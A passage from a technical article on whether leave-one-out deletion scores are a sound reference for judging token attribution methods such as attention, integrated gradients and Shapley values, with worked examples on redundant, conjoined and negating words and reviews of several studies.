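| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05–0.22 | 0.25–0.87 |
| The two versions of SHAP | 0.04–0.18 | 0.22–0.81 |
| Integrated gradients and the SHAP built on it | 0.39–0.55 | 0.65–0.97 |

On the BiLSTM, the results for film reviews resemble those of Jain and Wallace. The five attribution methods agree with one another fairly well, but attention does not agree well with them. On DistilBERT, the five methods show no such consensus, so attention is not an exception. Apart from SHAP and the methods it is built on, no two methods agree strongly. For the longer film reviews, DeepLIFT is closer to attention (0.25) than to integrated gradients (0.14). Even the two versions of SHAP, which are meant to estimate the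 same quantity, produce almost unrelated rankings.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. They see no reason to demand that attention correlate with established methods if those methods don't correlate with one another. They add that tau can be low even when readers would notice a similarity between the attributions. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", yet the average tau between them was 0.01. They also doubt that there is a single ideal ranking for every method to recover, especially when the answer depends on a contradiction between two words and neither is obviously more important.

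They suggest instead trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the use at hand, perhaps along with other diagnostic tests. The human check measures plausibility, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

Leave-one-out was not among the methods they tested, so their result concerns agreement as a standard and doesn't directly show that leave-one-out is a bad reference. It does limit how closely the other methods could have agreed with leave-one-out. Whenever two attributions order a pair of tokens differently, the leave-one-out ranking must contradict one of them, ignoring ties. On the shorter film reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have a mean tau of 0.05 on DistilBERT, so they disagree on 47.5% of pairs on average. Their disagreements with leave-one-out must add up to at least that much, so their average tau with it can't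 exceed 0.525. At most one of them could be close to leave-one-out, and we can't tell from these figures which one, or whether being close would make it more faithful.

### A test that is itself an attribution

The most fundamental objection would apply even if the methods agreed. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that any test based on changing the input is itself a way of scoring tokens, a criticism that Manna and Sett later drew on. When the change is the deletion of a single token, that way of scoring is leave-one-out, also called occlusion, so leave-one-out scores exactly 1 on the test by construction.

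Methods that approximate leave-one-out, such as gradient × input, share some of this advantage. If we remove a token by setting its vector e to zero, the output changes by approximately the gradient multiplied by e, which is the gradient × input score. The closer the network is to linear between e and zero, the closer the method's correlation with leave-one-out gets to 1.

LIME can come just as close to leave-one-out. If it is run only on the full text and the n copies that each lack one word, its linear model has a constant and n coefficients, so it fits the n + 1 outputs perfectly, and the coefficients are the leave-one-out scores. LIME normally uses copies with many words missing, which moves its scores away from leave-one-out. It can therefore do worse on the test for using these copies, even though they show how the network behaves when several words are absent.

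Ju and colleagues showed this bias using a BERT model trained on film-review sentences. They compared leave-one-out with two other methods. Marg scores a word by averaging over the words that could plausibly replace it, and HEDGE scores a group of words by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding. They then used each method's scores to choose 20% of the words in each sentence, altered those words, and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class.

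In the test that deleted words, leave-one-out scored highest with 0.541, ahead of Marg (0.477) and HEDGE (0.466). In the test that replaced words with plausible alternatives, Marg scored highest with 0.391, ahead of leave-one-out (0.378), and HEDGE was last again. A third test replaced the unimportant words with padding, and there HEDGE scored highest with 0.978, against 0.935 and 0.928 for the other two. Each method did best in the test that most resembled its own way of removing words. These tests alter several words at once and don't compute a rank correlation, but the leave-one-out correlation has the same weakness more directly, because its reference ranking is the output of one of the methods being compared.

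Other measures have similar problems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes a test of whether a method's scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on a baseline. Some methods guarantee this sum by design, so they pass trivially.

If leave-one-out scores were the correct attributions, other methods would be useful only as substitutes that take less compute. The correlation can't show that a new attribution method is more faithful than leave-one-out, because any improvement over leave-one-out would lower the correlation.

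The objection weakens Jain and Wallace's negative result less. Attention wasn't designed to imitate deletion, and they used the test to check how people were already reading heat maps. Someone who takes a dark patch on a word to mean that the output depends heavily on that word will often be wrong about what happens if the word is deleted. That finding holds whether or not deletion is the best way to define importance. Using the same number to rank attribution methods from most to least faithful is much harder to defend.

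### Recent uses

The measure is still in use. Manna and Sett computed it for six attribution methods in 2024, although they accept the circularity objection. They compare their own test with it and other established measures. Their test checks whether an attribution changes when a small edit to the text flips the model's prediction.

Several newer papers apply the same idea to units other than tokens. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) uses it to check what language models say about which features matter to their decisions. A model makes decisions from a table of features and lists the features it considers important. The researchers then leave out features, measure the loss in accuracy or F1, and compute Spearman's rho between the model's ranking and the ranking from removal. They call the result "self-decision faithfulness". They also call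 the ranking from removal the model's "actual" reliance on features, which treats it as ground truth, something Jain and Wallace declined to do.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when a model with public weights can stand in for a closed one, judging by whether deletions have similar effects in both. Median agreement between models was 0.451 when the deleted units were sentences and other segments of the prompt, but only 0.168 when they were single words. The paper also reports that attention is uninformative about the signed effect of a deletion, which is similar to the 2019 result but in newer models. This is partly expected, because an attention weight can't be negative and so can't indicate which way the output will move.

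*TICDA* (2026) introduces a method for scoring each row in a table of labelled examples that a model reads before classifying a new case. One of the paper's quality measures is "faithfulness with LOO". On this measure, TICDA scored 0.79 on one model, second to DemoShapley, and 0.67 on another, the best result for that model. It ran in under three seconds, at least a hundred times faster than leave-one-out. Closeness to leave-one-out is a reasonable measure for a fast substitute.

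The same experiments included finding mislabeled rows, a task with a known answer. TICDA did this significantly better than leave-one-out on the model where their agreement was 0.67.

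## Why does the test mislead when tokens duplicate or depend on each other?

A leave-one-out score measures how much the prediction changes when one token is removed and all the others stay. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", a classifier may need only one of the two words. Deleting either one then changes almost nothing, so both get scores near zero, even if they are the main reason for the prediction. In a phrase like "must see", where each word has little effect without the other, deleting either one removes most of the phrase's effect, so both can get high scores for the same contribution.

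### The output as a function of the tokens kept

Let N be the set of all tokens in a text, and let v(S) be the model's output when it receives only the tokens in a subset S. Then v(N) = f(x), the output on the full text, and v(∅) is the output on an empty text. Covert and colleagues base their account of removal-based explanations on such functions and require v(S) to depend only on the tokens kept. Unless otherwise stated, the examples below use one fixed way of removing tokens and measure the output in log-odds.

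A text of four tokens has 16 subsets, so v has 16 values, and the leave-one-out test uses only five of them.

We can rewrite any v as a sum with one term, m(T), for each group of tokens T. The term for the empty group is just the output on the empty text, so m(∅) = v(∅). The term for a single token is what it adds to an empty text:

m({a}) = v({a}) − v(∅).

The term for a pair is whatever remains of the pair's output after subtracting the terms for its parts:

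m({a, b}) = v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅).

Larger groups follow the same rule. If |T| is the number of tokens in T, then

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |U|) · v(U), summing over every U ⊆ T,

and adding the terms back up recovers the output:

v(S) = Σ m(T), summing over every T ⊆ S.

This is the Möbius expansion of v. A term for two or more tokens is an interaction. For a pair, it is positive when the two tokens add more together than they do separately, and negative when they add less.

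### Three ways to score one token

The simplest way to score a token is to add it to an empty text and measure how much the output changes. This change, m({i}), includes no interactions between tokens.

The leave-one-out score starts from the full text instead. Before the deletion, the output is the sum of all the terms. After it, only the terms for groups without token i remain. The score is therefore the sum of all the terms that disappeared:

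LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N∖{i}) = Σ m(T), summing over every T that contains i.

For the Shapley value, imagine adding the tokens to an empty text one at a time, in random order. The term m(T) enters the output when the last member of T arrives, and that token gets the credit for it. Each member of T comes last in 1/|T| of the orders, so on average they share the term equally:

Shapley(i) = Σ m(T)/|T|, summing over every T that contains i.

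*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) calls these three quantities the pure, full and partial effects of a feature. It classifies many existing methods by which effect they compute, and it lists Zeiler and Fergus's method of covering up one feature at a time under full effects. One of its examples is the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where removing an input means setting it to zero. Suppose all three inputs are 1. The pure effect of x₁ is 1, from the x₁ term alone. Its full effect, the leave-one-out score, is 3, because setting x₁ to zero also removes both products. Its partial effect, the Shapley value, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83.

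Shapley values always add up to v(N) − v(∅), the total effect of the text, because each term is divided among its tokens. The sum of the leave-one-out scores includes a pair's term twice and a three-token term three times, so it is too high if the interactions are positive and too low if they are negative. In the example, the total effect is 5, but the leave-one-out scores add up to 8.

### The linearity assumption

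If all the interactions are zero, a token has the same effect whatever surrounds it, so all three scores equal m({i}). Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and tie it to heat maps in particular. A heat map gives each word one number, which is enough only if a word's contribution doesn't depend on the other words. When the assumption holds, comparing an attribution with leave-one-out scores is a sound test because the three scores agree.

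The test can also work when the assumption fails. A rank correlation compares only the order of the tokens, and interactions don't always change that order. In the example from Fumagalli and colleagues, the leave-one-out scores are 3, 3 and 2, and the Shapley values are 1.83, 1.83 and 1.33. The sizes differ, but the order is the same, so tau-b is 1.

Without interactions between tokens, leave-one-out scores equal Shapley values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, claim that leave-one-out scores can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. They argue that a token comes last in 1/n of the orders, so its leave-one-out score enters its Shapley value with a weight of 1/n. Because the other orders normally contribute something too, they conclude that the two quantities must differ. This doesn't follow, because without interactions the other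 orders contribute exactly the missing (n − 1)/n of the leave-one-out score. Their own result about attention flow is an example. They define the output there as the total flow through one layer, and blocking one token doesn't affect the flow through the others, so leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are the same.

### Redundancy

Suppose a review contains the words "superb", "brilliant", "funny" and "film", and a classifier computes the log-odds that it is positive as

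v = 4·(a or b) + 1·c + 0.1·d.

The variables a, b, c and d stand for the four words in order, and each is 1 if its word is present and 0 if not. The classifier adds 4 if "superb" or "brilliant" is present, and still only 4 if both are. Since (a or b) equals a + b − ab, the expansion has a term of 4 for each of the two words and an interaction of −4 between them.

| Token | Effect alone | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
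|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| brilliant | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| funny | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 9.1 | 1.1 | 5.1 |

The full review has log-odds of 5.1, or a probability of 0.994. Removing both "superb" and "brilliant" lowers the log-odds to 1.1 and the probability to 0.75. Together, the two words matter far more than anything else in the review, but leave-one-out ranks them last.

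Suppose an attribution method returns the Shapley values. "Superb" and "brilliant" are tied in both the Shapley values and the leave-one-out scores, so that pair drops out of the calculation. Of the other five pairs, only "funny" and "film" are in the same order in both lists, so tau-b is (1 − 4)/5, or −0.6. A second method gives "superb" and "brilliant" a score of 0, "funny" 1 and "film" 0.1. Its tau-b is 1, even though it gives no credit to the two words that decide the outcome.

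This can also happen when the two words are only partial substitutes. If the interaction is −r instead of −4, each word has a leave-one-out score of 4 − r and a Shapley value of 4 − r/2. Leave-one-out ranks them below "funny" when r is greater than 3, which means they share more than three quarters of their evidence. When r is less than 3, both methods rank the words in the same order, and the Shapley values get a tau-b of 1.

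The example is also very short. Suppose the review has 20 words, the same two are redundant, and the two lists agree on the order of the other 18. Then 36 pairs disagree and 153 agree, so tau-b is 0.62. At 179 words, the average length of Jain and Wallace's film reviews, tau-b is 0.96. A single redundant pair therefore barely lowers the correlation in a long text, but this also means that tau barely changes when the two most important words move from the top of the list to the bottom.

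This weakness of removal methods was known before Jain and Wallace used them to check attention. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a tiny network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either to zero leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is also zero, because a small change to either input has no effect. Gradients and leave-one-out scores, whose agreement Jain and Wallace relied on, can therefore miss the same redundant words. DeepLIFT, the method the paper introduces, can credit both inputs if its reference input sets both to zero.

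Leave-one-out has the same problem with units other than tokens. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an example with two features in which leave-one-out assigns zero to both and so explains none of the performance. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies teams of language models collaborating on a task. When every member has an identical clone, the clone can do the work of a removed member, so the leave-one-out scores collapse. The paper excludes redundant teams from its main evaluation, partly because a failure there would mostly reflect the limits of leave-one-out rather than the difficulty of the task.

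### Conjunction

Next, suppose the review contains "must", "see", "funny" and "film", and the log-odds are

v = 4·(a and b) + 3·c + 0.1·d.

The classifier now adds 4 only if the input contains both "must" and "see". Neither word has any effect alone, and the expansion has a single interaction of +4.

Deleting either "must" or "see" removes the phrase's entire effect of 4, so the leave-one-out scores are 4, 4, 3 and 0.1. They add up to 11.1, although the total effect of the text is only 7.1, because they include the 4 twice. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 0.1, which add up to 7.1. "Funny" ranks below "must" and "see" by leave-one-out score but above them by Shapley value. The other three untied pairs have the same order in both lists, so tau-b is (3 − 2)/5, or 0.2.

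Leave-one-out is less clearly wrong here. Deleting "must" lowers the log-odds by 4, more than deleting "funny" does. The Shapley values are also reasonable, because "must" and "see" together add the 4 and each gets half. The correlation is low because the two methods count a joint effect differently, and neither list leaves out a word that matters.

Larger conjunctions inflate the scores more. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* gives an example with three inputs multiplied together, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Setting any input to zero makes the product zero, so each input gets a leave-one-out score of 24, and the scores sum to 72. The Shapley values would be 8 each.

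Some attribution methods have the opposite problem with conjunctions and give all the credit to one input. Shrikumar and colleagues found that one of their own DeepLIFT rules does this. When a network outputs the smaller of two positive inputs, the rule gives all the credit to the smaller one, although both are relevant. A leave-one-out comparison would reveal the error, because setting either input to zero brings the output to zero. So the test can catch a real error when tokens work together, even though it penalises a method for sharing the credit.

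### Negation

Interactions can also reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a model's sentiment score, where higher means more positive, is 0 for an empty text, 3 for "good", −1 for "not" and −3 for "not good". The interaction between the two words is −3 − 3 + 1 + 0, or −5.

| Token | Effect alone | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| not | −1 | −6 | −3.5 |

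Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the score from −3 to −1, so its leave-one-out score is −2. In this text, "good" makes the sentiment more negative because "not" negates it. Its Shapley value is positive because it averages this −2 with the +3 that "good" adds to an empty text.

The difference in sign doesn't affect the rank correlation here, because both lists put "good" above "not", so tau is 1. If the text also has a word that adds 0.2 regardless of the others, that word ranks above "good" in the leave-one-out list and below it in the Shapley list, and tau falls to 0.33. Ranking by absolute values returns tau to 1. Whether tau shows the disagreement therefore depends on the other words in the text and on whether the researcher keeps the signs.

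Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar reversal in a trained sentiment model. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model rated "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" 0.81 and an empty text 0.54. The word "but" had a negative effect when added alone, yet its Shapley value and leave-one-out effect were both positive. It also had strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". This makes sense because "but" signals a turn away from "bad".

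An earlier paper compared attributions for the phrase "used to be my favorite" and preferred its own method to leave-one-out and integrated gradients because only that method marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. Ju and colleagues object that asking which sign looks right only measures plausibility.

### Saturated probabilities

Measuring the output as a probability instead of in log-odds adds a complication, because probabilities can't go above 1. Suppose three words each add 3 to the log-odds and don't interact, and an empty text has log-odds of zero. The full text has log-odds of 9, or a probability of 0.9999. Deleting one word leaves log-odds of 6, or a probability of 0.9975, so the word's leave-one-out score is only 0.002. Adding the same word to an empty text raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, even though its effect in log-odds is 3 in both cases.

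Converting to probabilities has made three independent words look redundant. Whether tokens interact therefore depends partly on the scale, and a tiny change in a probability near 1 can correspond to a large change in log-odds. Switching to log-odds wouldn't help with the "superb" and "brilliant" classifier, because the scores there are already in log-odds and are still zero.

This squeezing can leave a rank correlation unchanged. With two classes, signed leave-one-out scores keep their order. Shapley values computed from probabilities also keep theirs if the words contribute independently to the log-odds, because adding the word with the larger log-odds contribution to any given context produces the higher probability. Rounding disturbs the order when it erases small differences.

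*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) studies models that take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. One of them, a commercial model called Jev, rounds its probabilities to two decimals. Depending on the version and the language, it gave the chosen option a rounded probability of 1.00 on 71% to 79% of the full texts. Most leave-one-out scores were then exactly zero, so the ranking of the words depended on the rule for breaking ties.

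A binary output has even less detail. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that if the output is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, leave-one-out makes each token look either critical or irrelevant.

Brom also shows that a high probability doesn't indicate how many words support it. For a Portuguese question about the time difference between California and New York, Laya, a model with public weights, gave its chosen option a probability of 0.997. One word, "horária", accounted for 0.995 of that. For a request to be notified about calendar events, the probability was 0.9999, and removing any single word didn't change the decision. Brom attributes this to redundant evidence. That may well be right, but the words may also have mattered little to some decisions in the first place. On 42% of the texts in the study, this version of Laya chose the same option for an empty text as for the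 full one. Leave-one-out scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Two kinds of error

The "superb" and "brilliant" example shows why they can't. Compare that classifier with another that ignores both words and always starts from 4:

v = 4 + 1·c + 0.1·d.

Both classifiers output 5.1 on the full review, and their outputs also match when any one token is deleted. Their leave-one-out scores are therefore identical, so any attribution gets the same tau on both, even though "superb" and "brilliant" supply most of the evidence in one classifier and none in the other. A different rank coefficient wouldn't help, because the leave-one-out scores would still be identical.

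The test can therefore fail a sound attribution and pass one that misses the decisive words. The Shapley values score −0.6 because they correctly credit "superb" and "brilliant", while the method that assigns both words zero gets a perfect score.

The false pass is probably the more dangerous error, because a good score gives nobody a reason to investigate. It also affects comparisons between methods, since a researcher who picks the method with the highest correlation on the redundant review would pick the one that ignores "superb" and "brilliant". Testing on more texts wouldn't fix this if many of them contain redundant words, because the error always favours methods that give those words low scores. How often trained models behave like this is an empirical question.

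A few extra runs can help explain why a token's leave-one-out score is zero. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect in context to classify the feature. A feature is "standalone" if the two effects are about the same, and "amplified" if the context strengthens the effect, as in a conjunction. It is "redundant" if another feature can do the same job, and "gated" if the context weakens or switches off its effect without replacing it. A feature with no relevant effect in either setting is "inactive".

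A token with a leave-one-out score of zero may be redundant, gated or inactive. Measuring each token's effect on its own separates the inactive tokens from the rest. For a text of n tokens, this takes only n + 1 more runs, one for each token and one for the empty text. In the example, it would distinguish the classifier that uses "superb" from the one that ignores it. But a one-word text is unlike the whole reviews the model was trained on, so effects measured this way may not be very reliable.

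### The case for leave-one-out

The leave-one-out scores still show exactly which single deletion would change the output most. Suppose an editor can cut one word from the review and wants to lower the classifier's positive score as much as possible. In the redundant review, cutting "funny" lowers it most. The Shapley values are highest for "superb" and "brilliant", but cutting either one alone leaves the score unchanged.

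*Shapley Sets* (2023) makes a related criticism of Shapley values, using the function X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃, where each input is 1 and has an average value of zero. The three Shapley values are equal because X₂ and X₃ split their joint contribution of 2. But changing X₂ or X₃ affects the output twice as much as changing X₁. Setting each input to zero in turn gives leave-one-out scores of 1, 2 and 2, which reflect this. The paper proposes scoring X₂ and X₃ as a group.

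Another argument for using leave-one-out as a reference, from *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, is that its scores depend only on a model's outputs and not on how the model computes them. In the paper's example, a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 by multiplying either the first two numbers first or the last two first. The result is 24 either way, and so is every input's leave-one-out score, but layer-wise relevance propagation gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12 in one case and 12, 6 and 6 in the other. This is a good reason to prefer leave-one-out to relevance propagation as a standard, but not to prefer it to Shapley values, which also depend only on the outputs.

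Users may even want redundant features to get low scores. *MinShap* (2026) points out that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds no information once the other features are known. Someone who wants to drop unnecessary features from a model needs to know which ones are still informative given the rest. Leave-One-Covariate-Out, a statistical relative of leave-one-out, tries to measure this. The paper adds that such methods can be unstable, while Shapley values are steadier when features are correlated. It suggests choosing how to combine a feature's effects across contexts based on the scientific question.

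The main argument for Shapley values as the better standard is that they satisfy certain conditions. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky list three and treat them as requirements for a faithful explanation. A token that doesn't change the output in any context should score zero. Two tokens that always have the same effect should get the same score. If the output is the sum of two functions, a token's score should be the sum of its scores for each function.

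Leave-one-out satisfies all three of these conditions, as its formula shows. It violates a fourth, efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the total effect of the text. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether importance scores need to add up. They do if the aim is to divide the credit for a prediction among the words, but not if the aim is to predict the effect of a deletion, because the effects of separate deletions don't generally add up.

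*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) criticizes Shapley values even as a way to divide credit. Under its logical definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features that guarantees the prediction and contains no unnecessary features. The paper reports that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs a classifier with three features that predicts class 1 exactly when feature 1 has the value 1. For an input with that value, the other two features can't change the prediction, yet both have larger absolute Shapley values than feature 1. This is because Shapley values also reflect cases where feature 1 is unknown, and the other features can then affect which class the model predicts. Leave-one-out gives both of them zero, since replacing either one while keeping feature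 1 doesn't change the prediction. These examples are constructed, and the logical definition is only one view of what matters, but they show that a low correlation with Shapley values doesn't prove leave-one-out wrong.

Shapley values also shrink as the number of duplicate tokens grows. If five words in the review could each supply the same 4 points of log-odds, each would get 0.8 and rank below "funny", which scores 1. Reading the scores one at a time would lead someone to underestimate the five words. Adding their Shapley values would recover the full 4, whereas their leave-one-out scores add up to zero.

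Leave-one-out scores measure only the effect of deleting a single token from the original text. Deleting "superb" from the original four-word review leaves the model's output unchanged, as its leave-one-out score predicted. But the deletion also raises the leave-one-out score of "brilliant" from 0 to 4, which can't be seen from the original scores.

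## How much does this matter in trained models?

Deleting "superb" changes the leave-one-out score of "brilliant" because the two words interact. For any tokens i and j, the Möbius expansion gives the size of such a change:

LOO(i) with j present − LOO(i) with j deleted = Σ m(T), summing over every T that contains both i and j.

For "brilliant" and "superb" this is 0 − 4 = −4. A researcher can run the same check on a trained model whose formula nobody knows by deleting a token, recomputing the other tokens' scores and seeing whether they change.

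### Removing one word after another

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed the least important word from an input, recomputed the importance of the rest, and repeated this for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They call this procedure input reduction. They applied it to a model that answered questions about a paragraph, one that answered questions about an image, and one that classified the sentence pairs in SNLI. They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence. To save computation, they approximated leave-one-out scores with gradients, which they say picked the same words for removal.

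In one question, "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", the word "advertisement" at one step had the highest leave-one-out score of the remaining words. Removing one other word gave it the lowest. These scores are changes in probability, so the scale could explain some of the shift, but it wouldn't usually move a word from first place to last.

The procedure shortened inputs to an average of 2.3 words for both kinds of question and 1.5 words for SNLI without changing the model's prediction. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People who saw the shortened questions about paragraphs had an F1 score of 31.7, compared with 80.6 for people who saw the full questions.

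This doesn't prove that the deleted words duplicated one another. The model still had the whole paragraph, which may have been enough to find the answer without the question. Feng and colleagues attributed much of the effect to overconfidence, since nobody had trained the models to be unsure about fragments. When they trained the models to be less certain on shortened inputs, the average shortened question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. So at least some of the original result came from how the models treated fragments.

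They also defend leave-one-out when a model doesn't rely on a word that a person would need. For example, a paragraph says where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" A person can't answer the question without "Broncos", but the model gives the same answer with the same confidence when the word is deleted. A low score for "Broncos" is therefore accurate. But if the model's failure to rely on a word appears only after several deletions, leave-one-out scores on the original question can't reveal it.

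### Every subset of a short text

Input reduction follows one path through the possible deletions. Brom tried all of them, on 1,000 short user requests in Portuguese and 1,000 in English. The models had to choose which of five intents each request expressed. Brom split each request into its words, or into eight spans if it had more than eight words, and ran the model on every subset of these units. This took at most 256 runs per request, and the median was 64, for six units. The output was the log-odds of the intent the model chose on the full request.

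Brom tested two versions of the open model, Laya, in each language. A fitted formula with one coefficient for each unit and one for each pair of units explained a median of 86% to 93% of the variance in the outputs, so interactions among three or more units added fairly little. These percentages combine the contributions of single units and pairs, so they don't show how much of the variance comes from interactions overall. They also weight all subsets equally, including the many that leave-one-out never uses.

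The coefficients have to be fitted to all the subsets. Brom also tried keeping only the Möbius terms for single units and pairs, but for the median request this predicted the outputs less accurately than their average did. The Möbius terms start from an empty text, so the dropped terms accumulate as more words are put back.

Comparing a trained model's leave-one-out ranking with its exact Shapley ranking measures the problem more directly. For one version of Laya, the mean Spearman's rho between the two was 0.57 on 770 Portuguese requests with at least five units. An attribution method that returned exact Shapley values would therefore average only 0.57 in a leave-one-out test on these requests. SLALOM, a surrogate model that approximates a transformer with a simpler formula, came closer to the Shapley ranking, at 0.84.

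Whether 0.57 counts against the Shapley values or against leave-one-out depends on which is the better standard, so it helps to test both rankings on another task. Brom deleted the units in the order of each ranking and, after each deletion, measured how far the log-odds had fallen from their starting value, then added up these falls. In the "superb" and "brilliant" review, the log-odds start at 5.1. The leave-one-out order deletes "funny" and "film" first, and the log-odds drop to 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 and 0. The Shapley order deletes the two decisive words first, and the log-odds are 5.1, 1.1, 0.1 and 0. The falls add up to 8.3 for leave-one-out and 14.1 for Shapley.

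If words didn't interact, deleting them in leave-one-out order would always lower the output as fast as possible. Even when they do interact, this order by definition starts with the single deletion that lowers the output most. Any disadvantage has to come from later deletions, after removing some words has changed what the others contribute.

Brom scored each order against every other possible order for the same request, on a scale where 1 means no order is faster. The Shapley order averaged 0.92 in Portuguese and 0.93 in English. The leave-one-out order did worse in all six comparisons across Laya and Jev, by 0.05 to 0.23. Someone might accept a gap of 0.05 to save computation, but a gap of 0.23 is too large for that.

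The gap was widest on Jev, because its probabilities were rounded. The leave-one-out order averaged 0.71 to 0.75 there, against 0.94 to 0.96 for the Shapley order. For 58% to 67% of the units, depending on the version and the language, the probability was 1.00 both with and without the unit. The rounded leave-one-out values were enough to identify the most important unit in only 17% to 21% of decisions. Shapley values also use subsets with more words missing, where the probability is more likely to be below 1.00.

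### Two requests that look alike

Laya was almost certain about both requests. The result for the time-difference request depended on the word "horária", while no single deletion changed the result for the calendar request. Brom attributed the calendar result to redundant evidence.

The deletion results suggest a different explanation. Brom deleted from none to all of the words in each request. On average across these deletions, 5% of the original probability remained for the time-difference request and 99.8% for the calendar request. The calendar average includes the empty request, so it can be that high only if Laya still gave its chosen option a probability of at least about 0.95 with every word gone.

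Several words with the same meaning can't explain that, because all of them had been deleted. The model more likely relied on the list of options and on habits from training. This version of Laya had learned to favour common intents, and given an empty request, it chose the most common of the five options 66% of the time. So the calendar request's leave-one-out scores are near zero because the model barely depended on the text.

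Redundancy does occur in the same model when the training encourages it. Brom trained Laya on pairs of invented words, either of which could signal the same intent, and the expected negative interaction appeared in every test request that contained such a pair.

The leave-one-out ranking does identify words that matter in real requests. Across four combinations of model version and language, deleting words in leave-one-out order left an average of 49% to 63% of the original probability, compared with 68% to 79% for a random order. However, the leave-one-out ranking is less reliable than a ranking that also accounts for what happens when other words are missing.

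Brom's study is a single-author preprint, and these results come from one data set of short requests. Deleting words also produces unnatural text. The methods ranked in a similar order when Brom replaced the removed words with unrelated ones, so the result is less likely to depend on the gaps left by deletion.

### Longer texts

Longer texts have more room for repetition. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compares several attributions with leave-one-out on BERT, using single sentences from SST and whole film reviews from IMDB. The researchers hid one token at a time by blocking the model's attention to it, recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class, and correlated these changes with each attribution using Pearson's r.

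Two of the attributions, AttnLRP and CP-LRP, are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. AttnLRP passes relevance back through both the attention weights and the vectors they combine, while CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and passes relevance back only through the vectors. The researchers also ran a deletion test, which compares the model's output when the tokens ranked least important are deleted first with its output when those ranked most important are deleted first. A larger difference means that the ranking better separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

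| Ranking | Pearson's r with leave-one-out, SST | Deletion result, SST | Pearson's r with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion result, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has the better deletion result, so the choice between the two methods depends on which test is used. The top three deletion results are close together, though, so the results on these single sentences aren't a strong reason to distrust leave-one-out.

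The IMDB results are harder to dismiss. Both versions of relevance propagation correlate only weakly with leave-one-out, yet their deletion results are about twice as good as those of leave-one-out. If leave-one-out scores were a nearly ideal reference, rankings so different from theirs shouldn't do that much better on another test that removes tokens.

Some of the difference comes from the tokens that leave-one-out ranks lowest. When the researchers removed the least important tokens first, the summary value of the model's output was 2.20 for leave-one-out, 2.85 for attention rollout and about 3.7 for the two versions of relevance propagation. A higher value means the tokens a method ranked low were easier to do without. Leave-one-out had the highest value on SST, but on IMDB the tokens at the bottom of its ranking evidently mattered more as a group than their individual scores implied,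 as "superb" and "brilliant" do in the invented review.

Redundancy is a likely cause. The researchers suggest that CP-LRP may have improved so little on AttnLRP's correlation for IMDB because longer texts have more correlated features, but they didn't test this by varying the amount of repetition. In a long review, most single deletions also have tiny effects, so small irregularities in the model could decide much of the order. Removing many tokens may also affect BERT in ways that removing one does not.

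The low correlations are harder to interpret because the researchers scale the scores for each text to add up to 1. If the original total is negative, this reverses the order of the scores and the sign of r, which could pull an average towards zero. It can't explain the weak deletion result for leave-one-out, since a reversal there would also be a fault in the ranking rather than an advantage for the other methods.

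These results suggest that, on longer texts, a token ranking can disagree with leave-one-out and still do better on another test of which tokens the model's prediction depends on. A low correlation with leave-one-out on such texts is therefore poor evidence that an attribution is unfaithful.

### How much do interactions add?

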